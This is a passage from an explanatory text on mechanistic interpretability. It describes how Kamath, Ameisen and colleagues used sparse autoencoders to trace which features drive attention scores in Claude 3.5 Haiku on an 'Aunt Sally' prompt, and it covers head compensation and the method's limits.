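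None of these methods identifies what a reader is looking for in the text. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by splitting the stream into features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express each stream vector as a sum of a few interpretable directions. If feature f has direction v_f and activation a_f, a head's attention score becomes a sum of terms

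    a_f(i) a_g(j) · v_fᵀ W_QK v_g

plus terms for constants and for whatever the features fail to capture. The second factor depends only on weights. The activations show which of these possible matches occur on the prompt.

The researchers applied this to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The heads that copied "Sally" were matching features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from only these heads' keys at "Sally", the model stopped copying and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. This intervention is close to path patching, since it changes the input to the keys of selected heads without changing their values.

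It also shows that other heads compensate for a change, which makes single links hard to test. The researchers had to change 3–10% of the model's heads to get the effect, but fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed. They suspect that heads in later layers otherwise start attending to "Sally" when the earlier ones stop.

This detail requires a sparse autoencoder for every layer of the residual stream, and the results apply to one prompt at a time. The method explains the attention score for each pair of positions but not the competition between positions in the softmax, so Kamath and colleagues still have to look by hand for features that keep a head from attending elsewhere.
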